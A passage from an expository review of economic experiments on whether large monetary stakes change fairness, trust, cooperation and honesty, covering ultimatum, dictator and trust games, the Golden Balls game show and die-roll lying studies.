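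| Sum in the second round | Pairs | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rupiah (about 2 days' spending) | 29 | 40% | 31% |
| 40,000 rupiah (about 18 days' spending) | 35 | 45% | 9% |
| 200,000 rupiah (about 3 months' spending) | 37 | 42% | 10% |
| 200,000 rupiah, imaginary | 40 | 40% | 45% |

The rejection rates exclude responders who had misunderstood how much they would receive. Slightly better offers could also explain part of the drop at higher stakes, so *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* compares responses to equal percentages. It estimates that a given offer was 17 percentage points more likely to be accepted at 200,000 rupiah than in the second round at 5,000. The difference is significant in a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.045), but a test of all three real-money groups together found no significant difference (*p* = 0.18). The 1995 working-paper version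 had concluded that responders were just as willing to reject a given percentage offer at high stakes, which suggests that the result is uncertain.

At least one student gave up a lot of money to punish a low offer. He turned down 41,000 rupiah, about a fifth of the largest sum being divided and roughly what he spent in a month. The high rejection rate with imaginary money is weaker evidence of willingness to punish, because those responders gave up nothing.

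### The missing low offers

Andersen and colleagues pointed out that researchers in these experiments cannot observe how often responders would reject very low offers if proposers rarely make them. Only 4 of the 250 offers at the highest stake in Slovakia were below 20 percent of the sum, as were only 2 of the 29 usable offers in Indonesia. Even if both of those Indonesian responders had accepted, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rejection rate of such offers would have run from zero to 84 percent.

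Recruiting more participants would add low offers only slowly. At the Slovak rate of 4 low offers in 250, an experimenter would need more than 6,000 high-stakes offers to collect 100 below 20 percent. The overall rejection rate is a poor substitute for the rejection rate of low offers because it mostly reflects responses to offers of 40 or 50 percent, which few responders reject at any stake.

Carpenter, Verhoogen and Burks (2005), in *The effect of stakes in distribution experiments*, ran into the same difficulty at Middlebury College in the United States. They had 19 pairs divide $10 and 20 pairs divide $100. Responders rejected only one of the 39 offers, $10 out of $100. The lowest offer each of the others would accept was evidently no higher than the one they received, but the researchers could not tell how much lower it was, or whether it fell when the sum rose.

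Experimenters can avoid the problem by asking each responder in advance for the lowest offer they would accept, as Straub and Murnighan did, but their players had only a small chance of being paid. Andersen and colleagues chose to guarantee payment and find a way to get more low offers.

### A year's income in Meghalaya

Researchers ran the ultimatum game in eight villages in Meghalaya, in north-east India, with sums of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees. The smallest sum was worth 1.6 hours of work and the largest 1,600 hours, or about 200 eight-hour days. To encourage low offers, they explained in the instructions that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount, so a proposer facing such a responder should offer very little. The median offer was 20 percent of the sum, about half of what proposers usually offer.

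Andersen and colleagues found that responders rejected a given percentage offer less often as the stake rose, and that the rejection rate approached zero at the highest stake. Rejecting an offer of 20 percent meant giving up 4 rupees, or about 19 minutes' pay, at the smallest stake and 4,000 rupees, or 40 days' pay, at the largest.

This is much better evidence against the inequality-aversion model than the Slovak results, because it concerns offers that the model expects many people to reject. The model predicts that anyone with *a* above 1/3 will turn down an offer below 20 percent, whatever the sum. If some villagers rejected such offers when dividing 20 rupees, similar villagers should have done so when dividing 20,000. Careless choices at the low stake might explain some of the difference, but people who strongly dislike being behind should reject low offers more consistently if they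 think more carefully at the high stake.

The hint in the instructions that rejection earns nothing is unlikely by itself to explain why rejections fell as stakes rose. Players at every stake had the same kind of instructions, so a general push towards accepting would have lowered rejections at all of them. The hint could explain the decline only if it was more persuasive when the sum was large. That is possible, since it is easier to act on when 40 days' pay is on offer.

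The villagers may also have accepted low offers without thinking them any fairer. Someone who resented being offered 4,000 rupees out of 20,000 may have needed the money too much to refuse it. Andersen and colleagues found no significant effect of wealth on responders' choices, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Rejecting the offer would also have cost another villager 16,000 rupees, or 160 days' pay, and a responder might have considered that too harsh a punishment for greed. The experiment shows that people stop punishing low offers when rejection costs both players enough, but it does not show which of these reasons explains the change.

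The instructions gave proposers an argument for offering little, which makes their behaviour much harder to interpret. A median offer of 20 percent does not show that people in Meghalaya were less fair than Indonesian students, whose instructions contained no such argument. A fall in offers between the lowest and highest stakes would not show that unprompted generosity declines as the sum grows, because proposers may have taken the argument more seriously when they could keep most of a year's income.

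### Why proposers do not offer much less

If responders become more willing to accept low offers, a proposer interested only in money should offer less. In the Slovak experiment, responders playing for 60 crowns accepted 76 percent of the offers between 40 and 44.5 percent of the sum. Someone who offered 42 percent would therefore have kept 58 percent about three times in four, for an average of 44 percent. Offering half earned slightly more, about 49 percent, because responders almost never rejected it. At 1,500 crowns, responders accepted 95 percent of the offers in the lower range, so offering 42 percent earned an average of 55 percent, more than offering half.

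Proposers in Slovakia seem to have learned from experience that smaller offers succeed when the stakes are high. Slonim and Roth found no significant difference in offers between the stakes in the first round, but offers at the higher stakes gradually fell over the ten rounds. Because the decline appeared only with experience, it looks more like a change of strategy than a weaker sense of fairness. The lack of a stake effect in a single round is also not good evidence of a firm commitment to fairness, because proposers may not yet know how responders will react to a large sum.

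Carpenter and colleagues suggest two reasons why proposers might keep offering nearly half when playing for large sums. Proposers may overestimate how many responders would reject a smaller offer, or they may be less willing to gamble when they have more to lose. In the Slovak example, offering 42 percent of 1,500 crowns was better on average but carried a 5 percent risk of leaving with nothing. Many people would accept that risk with an hour's pay at stake, but with three months' spending at stake they would rather take a nearly certain half.

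The Indonesian offers fit the second explanation. In the group that moved from 5,000 to 200,000 rupiah, the number of students who offered less than 20 percent fell from 9 of 37 to 3. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* reports no such fall in the group that played for 5,000 rupiah twice, so practice alone probably does not explain the change. Proposers became more generous at the higher stake, at least at the low end, but purely selfish people who feared losing the money to a rejection might have done the same.

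### Giving when nobody can refuse

The dictator game removes the fear of rejection. Carpenter and colleagues ran it alongside their ultimatum game, with the same two sums and student population.

| | $10 | $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average ultimatum offer | 45% (19 proposers) | 41% (20 proposers) |
| Average dictator gift | 33% (19 dictators) | 25% (21 dictators) |
| Median dictator gift | 40% | 20% |

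At both stakes, students gave less when the other player could not refuse. Students in this role, called dictators, gave an average of $3.30 (33 percent) when dividing $10 and $25 (25 percent) when dividing $100. The fall in the share was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39), and part of it came from one student who gave away all $10. Without that student, the average share at $10 would have been about 29 percent.

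The abstract of *The effect of stakes in distribution experiments* states that stakes have no effect on dictators' gifts, but the experiment was too small to support this. With about 20 dictators at each sum and gifts that varied so much, stakes would have had to change the average gift by about 21 percentage points for the researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. They could easily have failed to detect a real effect as large as the 8-point fall they observed.

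The inequality-aversion model does not describe dictators well either. It includes a second term for the discomfort of having more than the other player. A dictator who would give up more than 50 cents to avoid each dollar of that advantage does best by giving half, and one who would give up less does best by giving nothing, whatever the sum. Yet half of the dictators with $100 gave 20 percent or less, and the average gift was 25 percent, so at least some of them must have chosen an amount between nothing and half.

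### Thirty-one comparisons combined

*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 comparisons of smaller and larger sums from 21 papers, with 3,233 participants. It excluded games with imaginary money and games in which responders did not know how much the proposer was dividing. For each comparison, it subtracted the average share offered at the high stake from the average share offered at the low stake, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the offers. A positive effect size means that people offered a smaller share when the sum was larger.

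| | Comparisons | Average effect size | 95% interval | Median high stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offers | 13 | 0.017 | −0.101 to 0.135 | $100 |
| Dictator gifts | 18 | 0.145 | 0.022 to 0.269 | $20 |

The standard deviation of dictators' gifts at Middlebury was about 23 percent of the sum, so an effect of 0.145 standard deviations means dictators give about 3 percentage points less at the higher stake, for instance 25 percent instead of 28. Ultimatum offers vary less, and an effect of 0.017 is a change of about a fifth of a percentage point.

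The combined results show a small decline in dictators' gifts at higher stakes and no clear change in ultimatum offers. One would expect this pattern if fear of rejection supports offers at high stakes while generosity declines a little. However, the difference between the two effects, about 0.12, is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16), so the evidence that the games differ is weaker than the evidence for the result in each game.

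Among the ultimatum comparisons that varied the stakes within one population, the one in Meghalaya used the widest range. Larney and colleagues report that proposers there offered significantly smaller shares at higher stakes, but they calculate an effect of 0.27 with an interval from −0.09 to 0.62, which includes zero. Across the ultimatum studies, they found almost no relation between the size of the increase in stakes and the effect. There was a slight tendency for larger increases to lower offers more, but it would reverse without the Meghalaya study.

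For dictators, larger increases went with larger effects. Larney and colleagues fitted the equation

effect size = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(high stake / low stake).

A tenfold increase then gives an effect of about 0.20, and a hundredfold increase about 0.44, which would be a fall of roughly 10 percentage points at Middlebury's level of variation. The relation is uncertain (*p* = 0.09), and the evidence for very large increases comes mostly from one experiment. In Bangladesh, Leibbrandt and colleagues compared stakes of 100 taka and 10,000 taka (about 100 days' pay) in two versions of the dictator game, with 45 dictators each. The effect was 1.10, by far the largest in the collection, when dictators decided how much to give, but close to zero (−0.10) when the researchers described the decision as taking money from the other player.

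One explanation is that people find it easier to excuse a small gift than a large theft. But with only 21 people at the high stake in each version, chance could account for much of the gap. The results for dictators also varied more between studies than sampling error would produce, so the average of 0.145 probably hides real differences.

Income may influence how stakes affect giving. Raihani and colleagues ran online dictator games with $1, $5 and $10 in India and the United States. In the results that Larney and colleagues compiled, Indian participants gave a smaller share of the larger sums, with an effect of 0.32, while the effect for Americans was zero. The same dollars are worth more relative to typical earnings in India, so giving away the same share cost Indian participants more in relative terms. However, the difference between the countries narrowly misses statistical significance,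 and the two groups differ in more than income.

Publication bias is a smaller concern here than in much of experimental economics. Larney and colleagues found no statistical sign of it, and they note that early researchers welcomed the absence of a stake effect because it made their cheap experiments look reliable. The more serious limitation is that the typical dictator study multiplied the sum by only 4.5, to $20. The meta-analysis also covers only offers, so it does not test whether responders accept lower shares at high stakes.

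Larney and colleagues also excluded experiments in which people had earned the money they were dividing, because players in dictator games give less when they have worked for it. This makes the effect of stake size easier to isolate, but it also means the results describe only how people divide windfalls. Outside an experiment, someone deciding what to do with three months' income has usually worked for it.

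A larger experiment in 2021, *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, tested giving at sums well above the usual $20. Its 516 participants entered a lottery for €5, €100 or €1,000 and decided before the draw what fraction of the prize they would donate if they won. The fraction fell as the prize grew, in line with the dictator results. Even so, participants promised about 20 percent (€200) of the €1,000 prize, which was roughly a month's average salary for people their age. Promising €200 was probably easier than handing over €200 they already had, because most people who enter a lottery do not expect to win.

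## Trust, repayment and one-shot cooperation with large sums

A receiver in a trust game who keeps all the money betrays the person who supplied it, rather than just disappointing someone who had no claim to it, as a dictator would. If people feel a stronger duty to repay than to give, higher stakes should reduce the share repaid less than they reduce the share dictators give, which falls slightly as the sum grows.

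### What each transfer measures

A sender may send money because she expects repayment, because she doesn't mind gambling, or because she wants the stranger to have some of it anyway. Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson, in *Trust, Trust Games and Stated Trust*, describe how Cox separated generosity from the other motives in 2004 by running three games. The first was an ordinary trust game. In the second, the experimenter again tripled the transfer but the receiver could return nothing, so senders had no financial reason to give. They gave less than in the trust game, and Cox attributed the difference to trust.

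In the third game, Cox gave pairs of players the amounts that earlier senders' choices had produced, without telling them where the amounts came from. The second player could then pass money to the first. Second players gave less than receivers had returned in the trust game, and Cox counted the difference as reciprocity.

Generosity therefore accounts for part of both transfers. The share returned is still the cleaner measure, because the receiver moves last, knows what each choice will pay and so takes no risk. The table shows one pair of players at two stakes.

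| | Sender starts with $10 | Sender starts with $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender passes on half | $5 | $500 |
| Receiver holds, after tripling | $15 | $1,500 |
| Receiver returns 40 percent | $6 | $600 |
| Sender's gain from trusting | $1 | $100 |
| Sender's loss if nothing comes back | $5 | $500 |

The receiver returns 40 percent in both columns, which costs $6 in one and $600 in the other. Someone willing to give up at most $50 to repay a stranger would return the full 40 percent at the low stake but only about 3 percent at the high one. If receivers return the same proportion at both stakes, the amount they are willing to give up to repay a stranger must have grown in proportion to the stake.

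The sender's decision is harder to interpret. Suppose she believes that nine receivers in ten will return 40 percent of the tripled amount and the tenth will return nothing. Sending $5 earns her 40 cents on average, with a one-in-ten chance of losing the $5. Sending $500 earns her $40 on average, with the same chance of losing the $500. Many people would take the first gamble and refuse the second, even if they believed strangers were equally honest in both cases.

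### Two weeks' income in Bangladesh

In 2005, Johansson-Stenman and colleagues varied the stakes of a trust game in rural Bangladesh. Senders started with 40, 200 or 1,000 taka, in groups of 64, 59 and 62 participants, according to Karagözoğlu and Urhan.

In a related survey from 2003, the average household had an income of about 66 taka a day per adult, counting each child as half an adult. The smallest sum was therefore worth a little over half a day's income, the middle one three days' and the largest ($17) about 15 days'. A receiver whose partner sent the full 1,000 taka would hold 3,000 taka, or six and a half weeks' income.

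Senders sent a significantly smaller proportion of their money as the stake rose, though Johansson-Stenman and colleagues note that few kept everything even at the largest stake. According to Karagözoğlu and Urhan, the higher stakes did not affect repayment. Most receivers still returned a substantial fraction of the money at 1,000 taka.

This is encouraging evidence about reciprocity, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate decline. If the shares receivers returned had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, even 60 receivers at each stake would give only an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points. The stakes were also far below the six months' income offered in the Bangladeshi lying experiment.

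The fall in sending could have come from reluctance to gamble, weaker generosity or lower expectations of repayment. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to run Cox's games at every stake. In the 2003 survey, people said they trusted others more when little was at stake, which suggests that expectations played some part. If receivers repaid as well at 1,000 taka as at 40, senders who expected worse repayment at the higher stake were mistaken.

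### Fear of punishment in this life or the next

In *Trust, Trust Games and Stated Trust*, Johansson-Stenman and colleagues asked people in rural Bangladesh why they had sent or returned money in a trust game. The game had 256 senders, who each started with 200 taka, and 237 receivers. Senders passed on 46 percent on average, and receivers returned 46 percent of what they received. Only 5 percent of receivers kept everything.

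Interviewers visited people at home and turned their backs while each participant put money into a thick envelope and sealed it. Participants then ticked one or more boxes on a sheet to show their motives, and sealed the sheet in an envelope too.

| Motive, among people who sent or returned something | Senders | Receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment, in this life or afterwards, for not being generous | 50% | 54% |
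| The other person probably needs the money more | 26% | 32% |
| It would be unfair to send nothing | 21% | 30% |
| Expected to gain from sending | 23% | Not offered |

About half of the people in both roles named fear of punishment, while fewer than a quarter of senders named the motive economists usually mean by trust. The researchers point out that Muslims expect judgement after death and Hindus believe conduct in this life affects the next. They conclude that apparent altruism may sometimes be long-term self-interest.

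Even when experimenters seal the envelopes and turn their backs, a believer may still feel watched. If she also expects harsher divine punishment for withholding a larger sum, she could repay the same proportion at any stake without caring about the sender. This could help explain the steady repayment in the 2005 study, but the researchers asked about motives only at 200 taka, so they could not tell whether fear of punishment grew with the stakes.

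The answers should be interpreted with some caution. The researchers suggested the punishment motive, in a short list that they read aloud because many participants could not read. They also combined divine and earthly punishment in one option, so someone who chose it may have been thinking of gossip in the village. People gave their reasons after deciding about the money, and a pious reason may have come to mind more easily than a selfish one. Receivers who named punishment returned 50 percent on average, against 43 or 44 percent among those who named need or unfairness, but the difference was not statistically significant.

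The published version, *Trust, trust games and stated trust* (2013), gives less prominence to the fear of punishment. Its abstract emphasises trust and need as motives and does not mention punishment.

Receivers also did not return a larger share to more generous senders. In a regression that adjusted for motives and personal characteristics, receivers whose partner sent 75 percent of the money returned a share about 2 percentage points lower than those whose partner sent 25 percent (margin of error about ±7 points). Many receivers seem to have followed a rule about how much to give back, regardless of how much the sender had sent. Such a rule could easily produce the same proportion at different stakes, but it is not reciprocity in the strict sense of answering kindness with kindness.

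### Trust games in other countries

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. The amount people sent depended significantly on whether the experimenter paid everyone or only a random selection, and on whether the other player was real or simulated. Repayment depended on the multiplier, whether people played both roles and whether they were students. The abstract mentions no effect of stake size on sending or returning. This is weak evidence that stakes don't matter, because an abstract lists only the main results.

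In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version covering 84 replications, Johnson and Mislin measured the stake as the sender's starting money, adjusted for purchasing power. They expected senders who started with more to send less, because people in lottery experiments avoid risk more as the stakes rise. Randomly assigning stakes within one population, as in Bangladesh, tests this better than comparing separate experiments.

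*Trust building among strangers* (Ho and Weigelt, 2005) reports the opposite of the Bangladeshi result for senders. The experiment used a trust game with several stages, in which players could keep trusting each other or take the accumulated gains. The 386 participants, from the United States, China and Singapore, played ten rounds with strangers they would not meet again. When the researchers multiplied the stake by ten, players became more trusting and more trustworthy, although most still claimed the entire gain.

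Karagözoğlu and Urhan also describe a centipede game by Parco and colleagues, in which three players take turns either claiming most of a growing pot or passing it on. Far more first players claimed the pot immediately when the stakes were high. Karagözoğlu and Urhan report figures of 25 and 83 percent but also call the increase fifteenfold, which is inconsistent. A player may claim the pot early because she expects the next person to do so, so this is evidence about distrust as much as greed. Only 30 people took part, in two groups of 15.

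In public goods games, each member of a group chooses how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2008) found in *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?* that raising the stakes did not significantly change how much people contributed or how much they spent on punishing others.

### Split or steal

Television producers can offer prizes that researchers cannot afford. In *Golden Balls*, a British show that ran from 2007 to 2009, two finalists each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both chose to split, they shared it equally. If only one chose to steal, that person took everything, and if both did, neither got anything. The finalists had not met before the show and could not make a private deal.

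The final resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. It is a weak version, because a player whose opponent steals gets nothing either way. Splitting costs a player money only if the other player also splits. With a jackpot of £20,000, that cost is £10,000, nearly six months' median pay in Britain at the time.

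*Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) covers 574 of these decisions from 287 episodes. The average jackpot was £13,416, the median £4,300 and the largest £100,150. About one finalist in five played for more than a year's median earnings.

Overall, 53 percent of finalists chose to split. Of the 94 who played for £500 or less, 73 percent did. The rate fell to about 45 percent as the jackpot grew and then stayed roughly level. Van den Assem and colleagues detected no further decline above £1,500, which was less than four weeks' median pay.

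The results show that cooperation fell as the sums grew, but by less than one would expect if most people were honest only because the sums were small. The evidence is weaker for the largest sums. Only 38 people played for more than £50,000, so the margin of error on their cooperation rate is about ±16 percentage points.

Chance strongly influenced the jackpots, so comparisons between prizes are more reliable than in some other game shows. The producers filled each jackpot by drawing balls that contained hidden amounts of cash, and each "killer" ball divided the running total by ten. In the American show *Friend or Foe*, contestants built up the prize by answering trivia questions, so those playing for large sums may have differed in education or income from those playing for small ones. Researchers who studied that show found that cooperation hardly depended on the stake, which averaged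 about $3,500. Belot and colleagues found that cooperation rose with the stake on a similar Dutch show, where the median stake was €1,683.

### When £500 seems like a small sum

The finalists treated £500 as a small sum, although it is more than 15 times the largest prize in Abeler and colleagues' collection of dice and coin experiments. Van den Assem and colleagues call this the "big peanuts" effect. On their account, someone who has just seen a possible jackpot of £50,000 regards £500 as trivial and sees little to lose by looking generous on television. The same person might find £500 very tempting in a laboratory.

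They tested this using the highest jackpot still possible before the last balls were drawn, which the host always announced. If people judge the money by comparison, a given jackpot should seem smaller when the possible jackpot was larger, and cooperation should be higher. In the earliest episodes, doubling the possible jackpot raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points among finalists playing for the same actual sum.

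This effect was significant in the first 149 episodes but not in the remaining 138. A plausible explanation is that later contestants had watched the show and learned what a normal jackpot was. But the effect was not significant across all episodes (*p* = 0.14), so the evidence for it depends on separating early episodes from late ones.

The game show *Deal or No Deal* provides some support, although it involves risk rather than cooperation. Contestants became willing to gamble with thousands of euros after losing the chance to win far more. When Post and colleagues recreated the show in classrooms, students made similar choices whether the average prize was €40 or €400. Both groups behaved much like the television contestants, who played for an average of €400,000.

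If context matters this much, the amount of money that would tempt someone to cheat depends on what other prizes they compare it with. Someone might cheat for £500 when the usual prize is £5, but refuse to when £50,000 seems possible. An experimenter who gives one group high stakes and another low stakes may therefore see little difference in cheating, because each group sees only its own prize.

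### The audience, the contestants and their promises

Finalists chose in front of a television audience. Some may have split to avoid looking selfish, while others may have stolen for fear of looking foolish if they split and their opponent stole. A finalist who expected the other to steal could also look kind by splitting and expect to lose no money by it, so some of the 45 percent who cooperated at high stakes may not have expected to give up anything.

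Every episode was televised, so the presence of an audience alone cannot explain the difference in cooperation between small and large jackpots. But viewers might think it petty to steal £100 and understandable to steal £50,000, in which case cooperation would fall partly because stealing became less embarrassing. The show provides no data on how the same people would have behaved in private.

Contestants were also unusual because they had applied to take part, passed an audition and reached the final by surviving two votes. The producers wanted a good mix of characters on each show. In the first round, 41 percent of the eventual finalists lied about their hidden balls, but players seem to have accepted this as bluffing, and finalists did not punish opponents for it. The way contestants were selected affects how far the overall cooperation rate applies to other people, but it matters less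 for comparing jackpots, because the draw came after the auditions.

The two finalists talked before choosing, and 53 percent of finalists explicitly promised to split. Those who promised were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so. This may be because people felt bound by their word, because those who already intended to split were more likely to promise, or both, and the data can't be used to separate these explanations. On the Dutch show, Belot and colleagues found a similar link for voluntary promises but none for promises the host requested.

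Finalists were about 8 percentage points less likely to split when their opponent had promised to split, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both finalists split in 31 percent of episodes, compared with the 28 percent expected from random pairing, so the conversation did little to coordinate their choices.

Finalists whose opponent had earlier voted to remove them from the show were about 21 percentage points less likely to split. Only 28 people were in this position, but the result suggests that negative reciprocity can survive when the sums are large. However, finalists who stole for revenge also had a financial reason to steal, so this is a much easier test than an ultimatum game, where rejecting a large offer means giving up money.

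### A gift of $10,000

Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, studied what people did with money that was already theirs. Two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 adults in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, participants spent more than $6,400 on purchases that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 donated to charity.

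The larger figure shows considerable generosity but is weak evidence of how people treat strangers. The $4,700 or so that did not go to charity includes spending on family and friends, whom participants already cared about and who might help them in return. Donating to charity is closer to giving in a dictator game, though a donor usually chooses a cause she values, while a dictator knows nothing about the other player.

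Participants also reported their spending to the researchers, which gave them a reason to make it look generous. Some may have felt obliged to pass on the generosity they had just received. According to the news site Big Think, the researchers recruited them through TED's social media channels and told them to spend all the money within three months. TED followers may be more interested than most people in good causes, and participants had less reason to keep the money if they could not save it.

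The experiment had no group that received $100, so it cannot show whether people share a smaller proportion of larger gifts. The roughly 17 percent that went to charity is close to the 20 percent that lottery participants promised from a €1,000 prize in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the participants and the spending rules were so different.

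## Internalized norms compared with cooperation that depends on future rewards

In everyday life, people are often honest to protect a continuing relationship, as when a supplier delivers what she promised because she wants the next order. This strategic cooperation should fail once the gain from cheating exceeds the relationship's remaining value, but an internalized norm might hold beyond that point.

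### How large a gain breaks cooperation

Suppose the supplier earns 10 from a customer in every period, and cheating once would bring an immediate gain but end the relationship. She values later income less, either because she is impatient or because the relationship might end anyway. With a discount factor of 0.9, income in the next period is worth 90 percent as much to her as the same income now. The future of the relationship is then worth

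10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.9³ + … = 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90.

If she cares only about money, she will cheat for a gain of 100 but not for 80. If cheating also has an inner cost *C*(*g*), which may depend on the gain *g*, she cheats when

*g* > 90 + *C*(*g*).

If cheating always feels as bad to her as losing 50, she therefore cheats only when the gain exceeds 140. If it feels as bad as losing half the gain, she cheats only when the gain exceeds 180, because the remaining half is then more than 90.

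| Inner cost of cheating | Breaking point with a future worth 90 | Breaking point with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0 |
| Fixed at 50 | 140 | 50 |
| Half the gain | 180 | 0 |
| Equal to the gain or larger | None | None |

An internalized norm can therefore be weaker than a strategic motive. The supplier with a fixed aversion to cheating, equivalent to losing 50, would cheat a stranger for 60, while a purely selfish supplier would refuse 60 to keep her customer. An internalized norm prevents cheating at any stakes only if the aversion keeps up with the gain.

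Inner costs can also matter in an ongoing relationship without affecting how people treat strangers. Someone whose inner cost is half of what she gains by cheating will cheat a stranger for any sum, so she appears to have no scruples in a one-shot game. With a regular customer, the same scruples double the gain needed to make her cheat.

Strategic cooperation can also fail when the stakes have not grown. If the customer has only a one-in-ten chance of discovering the fraud, cheating costs the supplier 9 on average instead of 90, so a selfish supplier will cheat for any gain above 9. A fixed aversion to cheating, equivalent to a loss of 50, would raise that threshold to 59. If the supplier is about to retire, she has no future business to lose, and only this aversion can deter her.

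But strategic cooperation can survive much higher stakes if the value of the relationship grows with them. If all the sums were 100 times larger, the relationship would pay 1,000 a period and its future would be worth 9,000. A selfish supplier would still refuse to cheat for 8,000, and a fixed reluctance to cheat, equivalent to 50, would add almost nothing to her restraint. Strategic cooperation is at risk when a single gain is large compared with the relationship's future value, such as a chance to steal a year's revenue.

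To compare internalized norms directly with the expectation of future rewards, experimenters would have to randomly assign people to a small or large one-time gain, and to a stranger or a lasting partner. One-shot experiments can only help measure how reluctant people are to violate the norms they have internalized.

### People who respond to money in opposite ways

People's inner costs may differ in size and in how they change with the prize. Experimenters who give each person only one prize cannot easily detect such differences, so Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) studied the same people at several prizes. They ran two experiments with repeated die rolls and incentives of more than €100, and described four kinds of people:

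- "Honest individuals" did not cheat even for large payoffs.
- "Brazen liars" would cheat for practically any payoff.
- "Corruptible individuals" cheated more as the payoff grew.
- "Small sinners" tended to cheat less as the payoff grew.

Repeated rolls make it possible to study individuals because luck evens out. Suppose people roll ten times at each prize, with a one-in-six chance of winning each roll. An honest person would win six or more times at a given prize in only about one in 400 sets of ten rolls, so a frequent liar is easy to recognise. A small change in behaviour is harder to distinguish from luck. About 4 in 100 honest people would win at least three times at the small prize and never at the large one, and so would appear to lie only for the small prize.

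If two of these groups change in opposite directions, the overall lying rate can stay flat. The table shows how many in each group lie among 100 imaginary people who all rolled a losing number.

| Group | People | Lie for €1 | Lie for €100 | Lie for €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest individuals | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Brazen liars | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Corruptible individuals | 25 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
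| Small sinners | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 35 | 55 |

Between €1 and €100, the total stays at 35 although 30 people change their behaviour. The last column shows the total if half of the people who looked honest at €100 have a temptation threshold between €100 and €10,000. An experimenter who stopped at €100 would see no sign of the increase at higher stakes.

A test with small sums would also misjudge many of these people. Of the 35 who lie for €1, 15 would be honest with €100 at stake, and of the 65 who are honest at €1, 15 would lie for €100. An employer who used this test to choose a cashier would turn away some people who could be trusted with larger sums and hire others who could not.

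*Who lies?* (2018) cites Hilbig and Thielmann for the finding that the share of dishonest people stays fairly stable even when stakes rise substantially. In their own abstract, Hilbig and Thielmann emphasise that incentives do matter, mainly for corruptible individuals and small sinners. Both descriptions can be right if these two groups react in opposite ways and the changes roughly cancel out, which may explain why researchers describe the same experiments so differently.

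Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, ran the 20-round experiment in which lying fell at the highest payoffs. The computer recorded each true number, so the researchers did not have to allow for luck. They assigned each of 560 participants at the University of Rennes to one payoff level and classified participants by how often they lied when they could gain from it.

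| Payoff for reporting 1 to 6 | Participants | Never lied | Lied in some rounds | Lied in every round they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.10 to €0.60 | 160 | 35.6% | 51.9% | 12.5% |
| €1 to €6 | 215 | 30.7% | 57.7% | 11.6% |
| €4 to €24 | 185 | 48.1% | 46.5% | 5.4% |

The share who lied at every opportunity fell by more than half between the lowest and highest payoffs, a drop that would occur by chance in only about 2 percent of experiments. Some people who would lie at every opportunity for 50 cents evidently have scruples about lying for €20. Those who lied only some of the time also lied less often at the highest payoffs, in 35 percent of rounds compared with 44 percent at the lowest.

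Each participant faced only one level of payoffs, so these figures show only the net change. A few people might have become more willing to lie for €20 while a larger number became less willing. The sums were also much smaller than the largest in Hilbig and Thielmann's experiments, so corruptible people who would lie only for more than €20 would have looked honest.

Balasubramanian, Bennett and Pierce (2017), in *The wages of dishonesty*, paid online workers in India a bonus for each head they reported from six simultaneous coin flips. The largest rewards exceeded the participants' average daily wages. Lying increased as the reward rose from $0.50 to $3 per head and fell at higher rewards, a relationship that Le Maux and colleagues describe as hump-shaped.

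A mixture of people could produce this hump. Lying would rise and then fall if most corruptible workers started lying for less than $3 and small sinners began to hold back only above $3. The same curve would appear if individual workers lied only for medium sums, because their fear or guilt grew faster than the reward.

Some of the workers may have been protecting future income. At $3 per head, someone who claimed six heads would earn $18, twice the honest average of $9, and an honest worker gets six heads only once in 64 attempts. A worker who depends on online jobs might worry that such an expensive claim would attract attention and that she would lose later work. If so, strategic cooperation would partly explain why lying fell at high rewards, even though the coin flips were a one-time task.

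### Why honesty at one prize says little about a larger one

If anyone who would lie for a small sum would also lie for a larger one, the share of losers who lie at a prize *S* estimates the share of people whose temptation thresholds are below *S*. Everyone else's threshold remains unknown.

Because small sinners become more honest as the sum grows, the lying rate at a given sum is only a minimum estimate of how many people would lie for that sum or a smaller one. In the imaginary group, 35 people lie for €100, but at least 50 have thresholds of €100 or less, because 20 of the small sinners would lie for €1.

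These experiments provide little evidence about large sums, as the San Diego mind game illustrates. In the basic version, about 18 percent of losers lied for $1 and 39 percent for $50, a rise of about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the prize. If that trend continued, 64 percent would lie for $5,000 and 88 percent for $500,000. But the data are also consistent with the rate staying at 39 percent for both sums, which would happen if everyone who stayed honest at $50 would never lie for money.

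Even a result with no lying would not settle the question. If none of 100 losing participants lied for $1,000, up to 3 percent of people in general might still lie for that sum, and the experiment would provide no direct evidence about how people would behave for $10,000.

Only larger prizes can extend the known part of the distribution of people's thresholds for lying. Hilbig and Thielmann's honest individuals resisted sums of more than €100, but €100 was only about a day and a half's pay at the German minimum wage in 2017. In Bangladesh, 16 of 30 senders lied when a successful lie would bring them several weeks' household income. With so few people, the 95 percent interval for that share runs from about 36 to 70 percent. Concern for the receiver may also have kept some senders honest, so their thresholds for a harmless lie could be lower.

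### Guilt as a commitment

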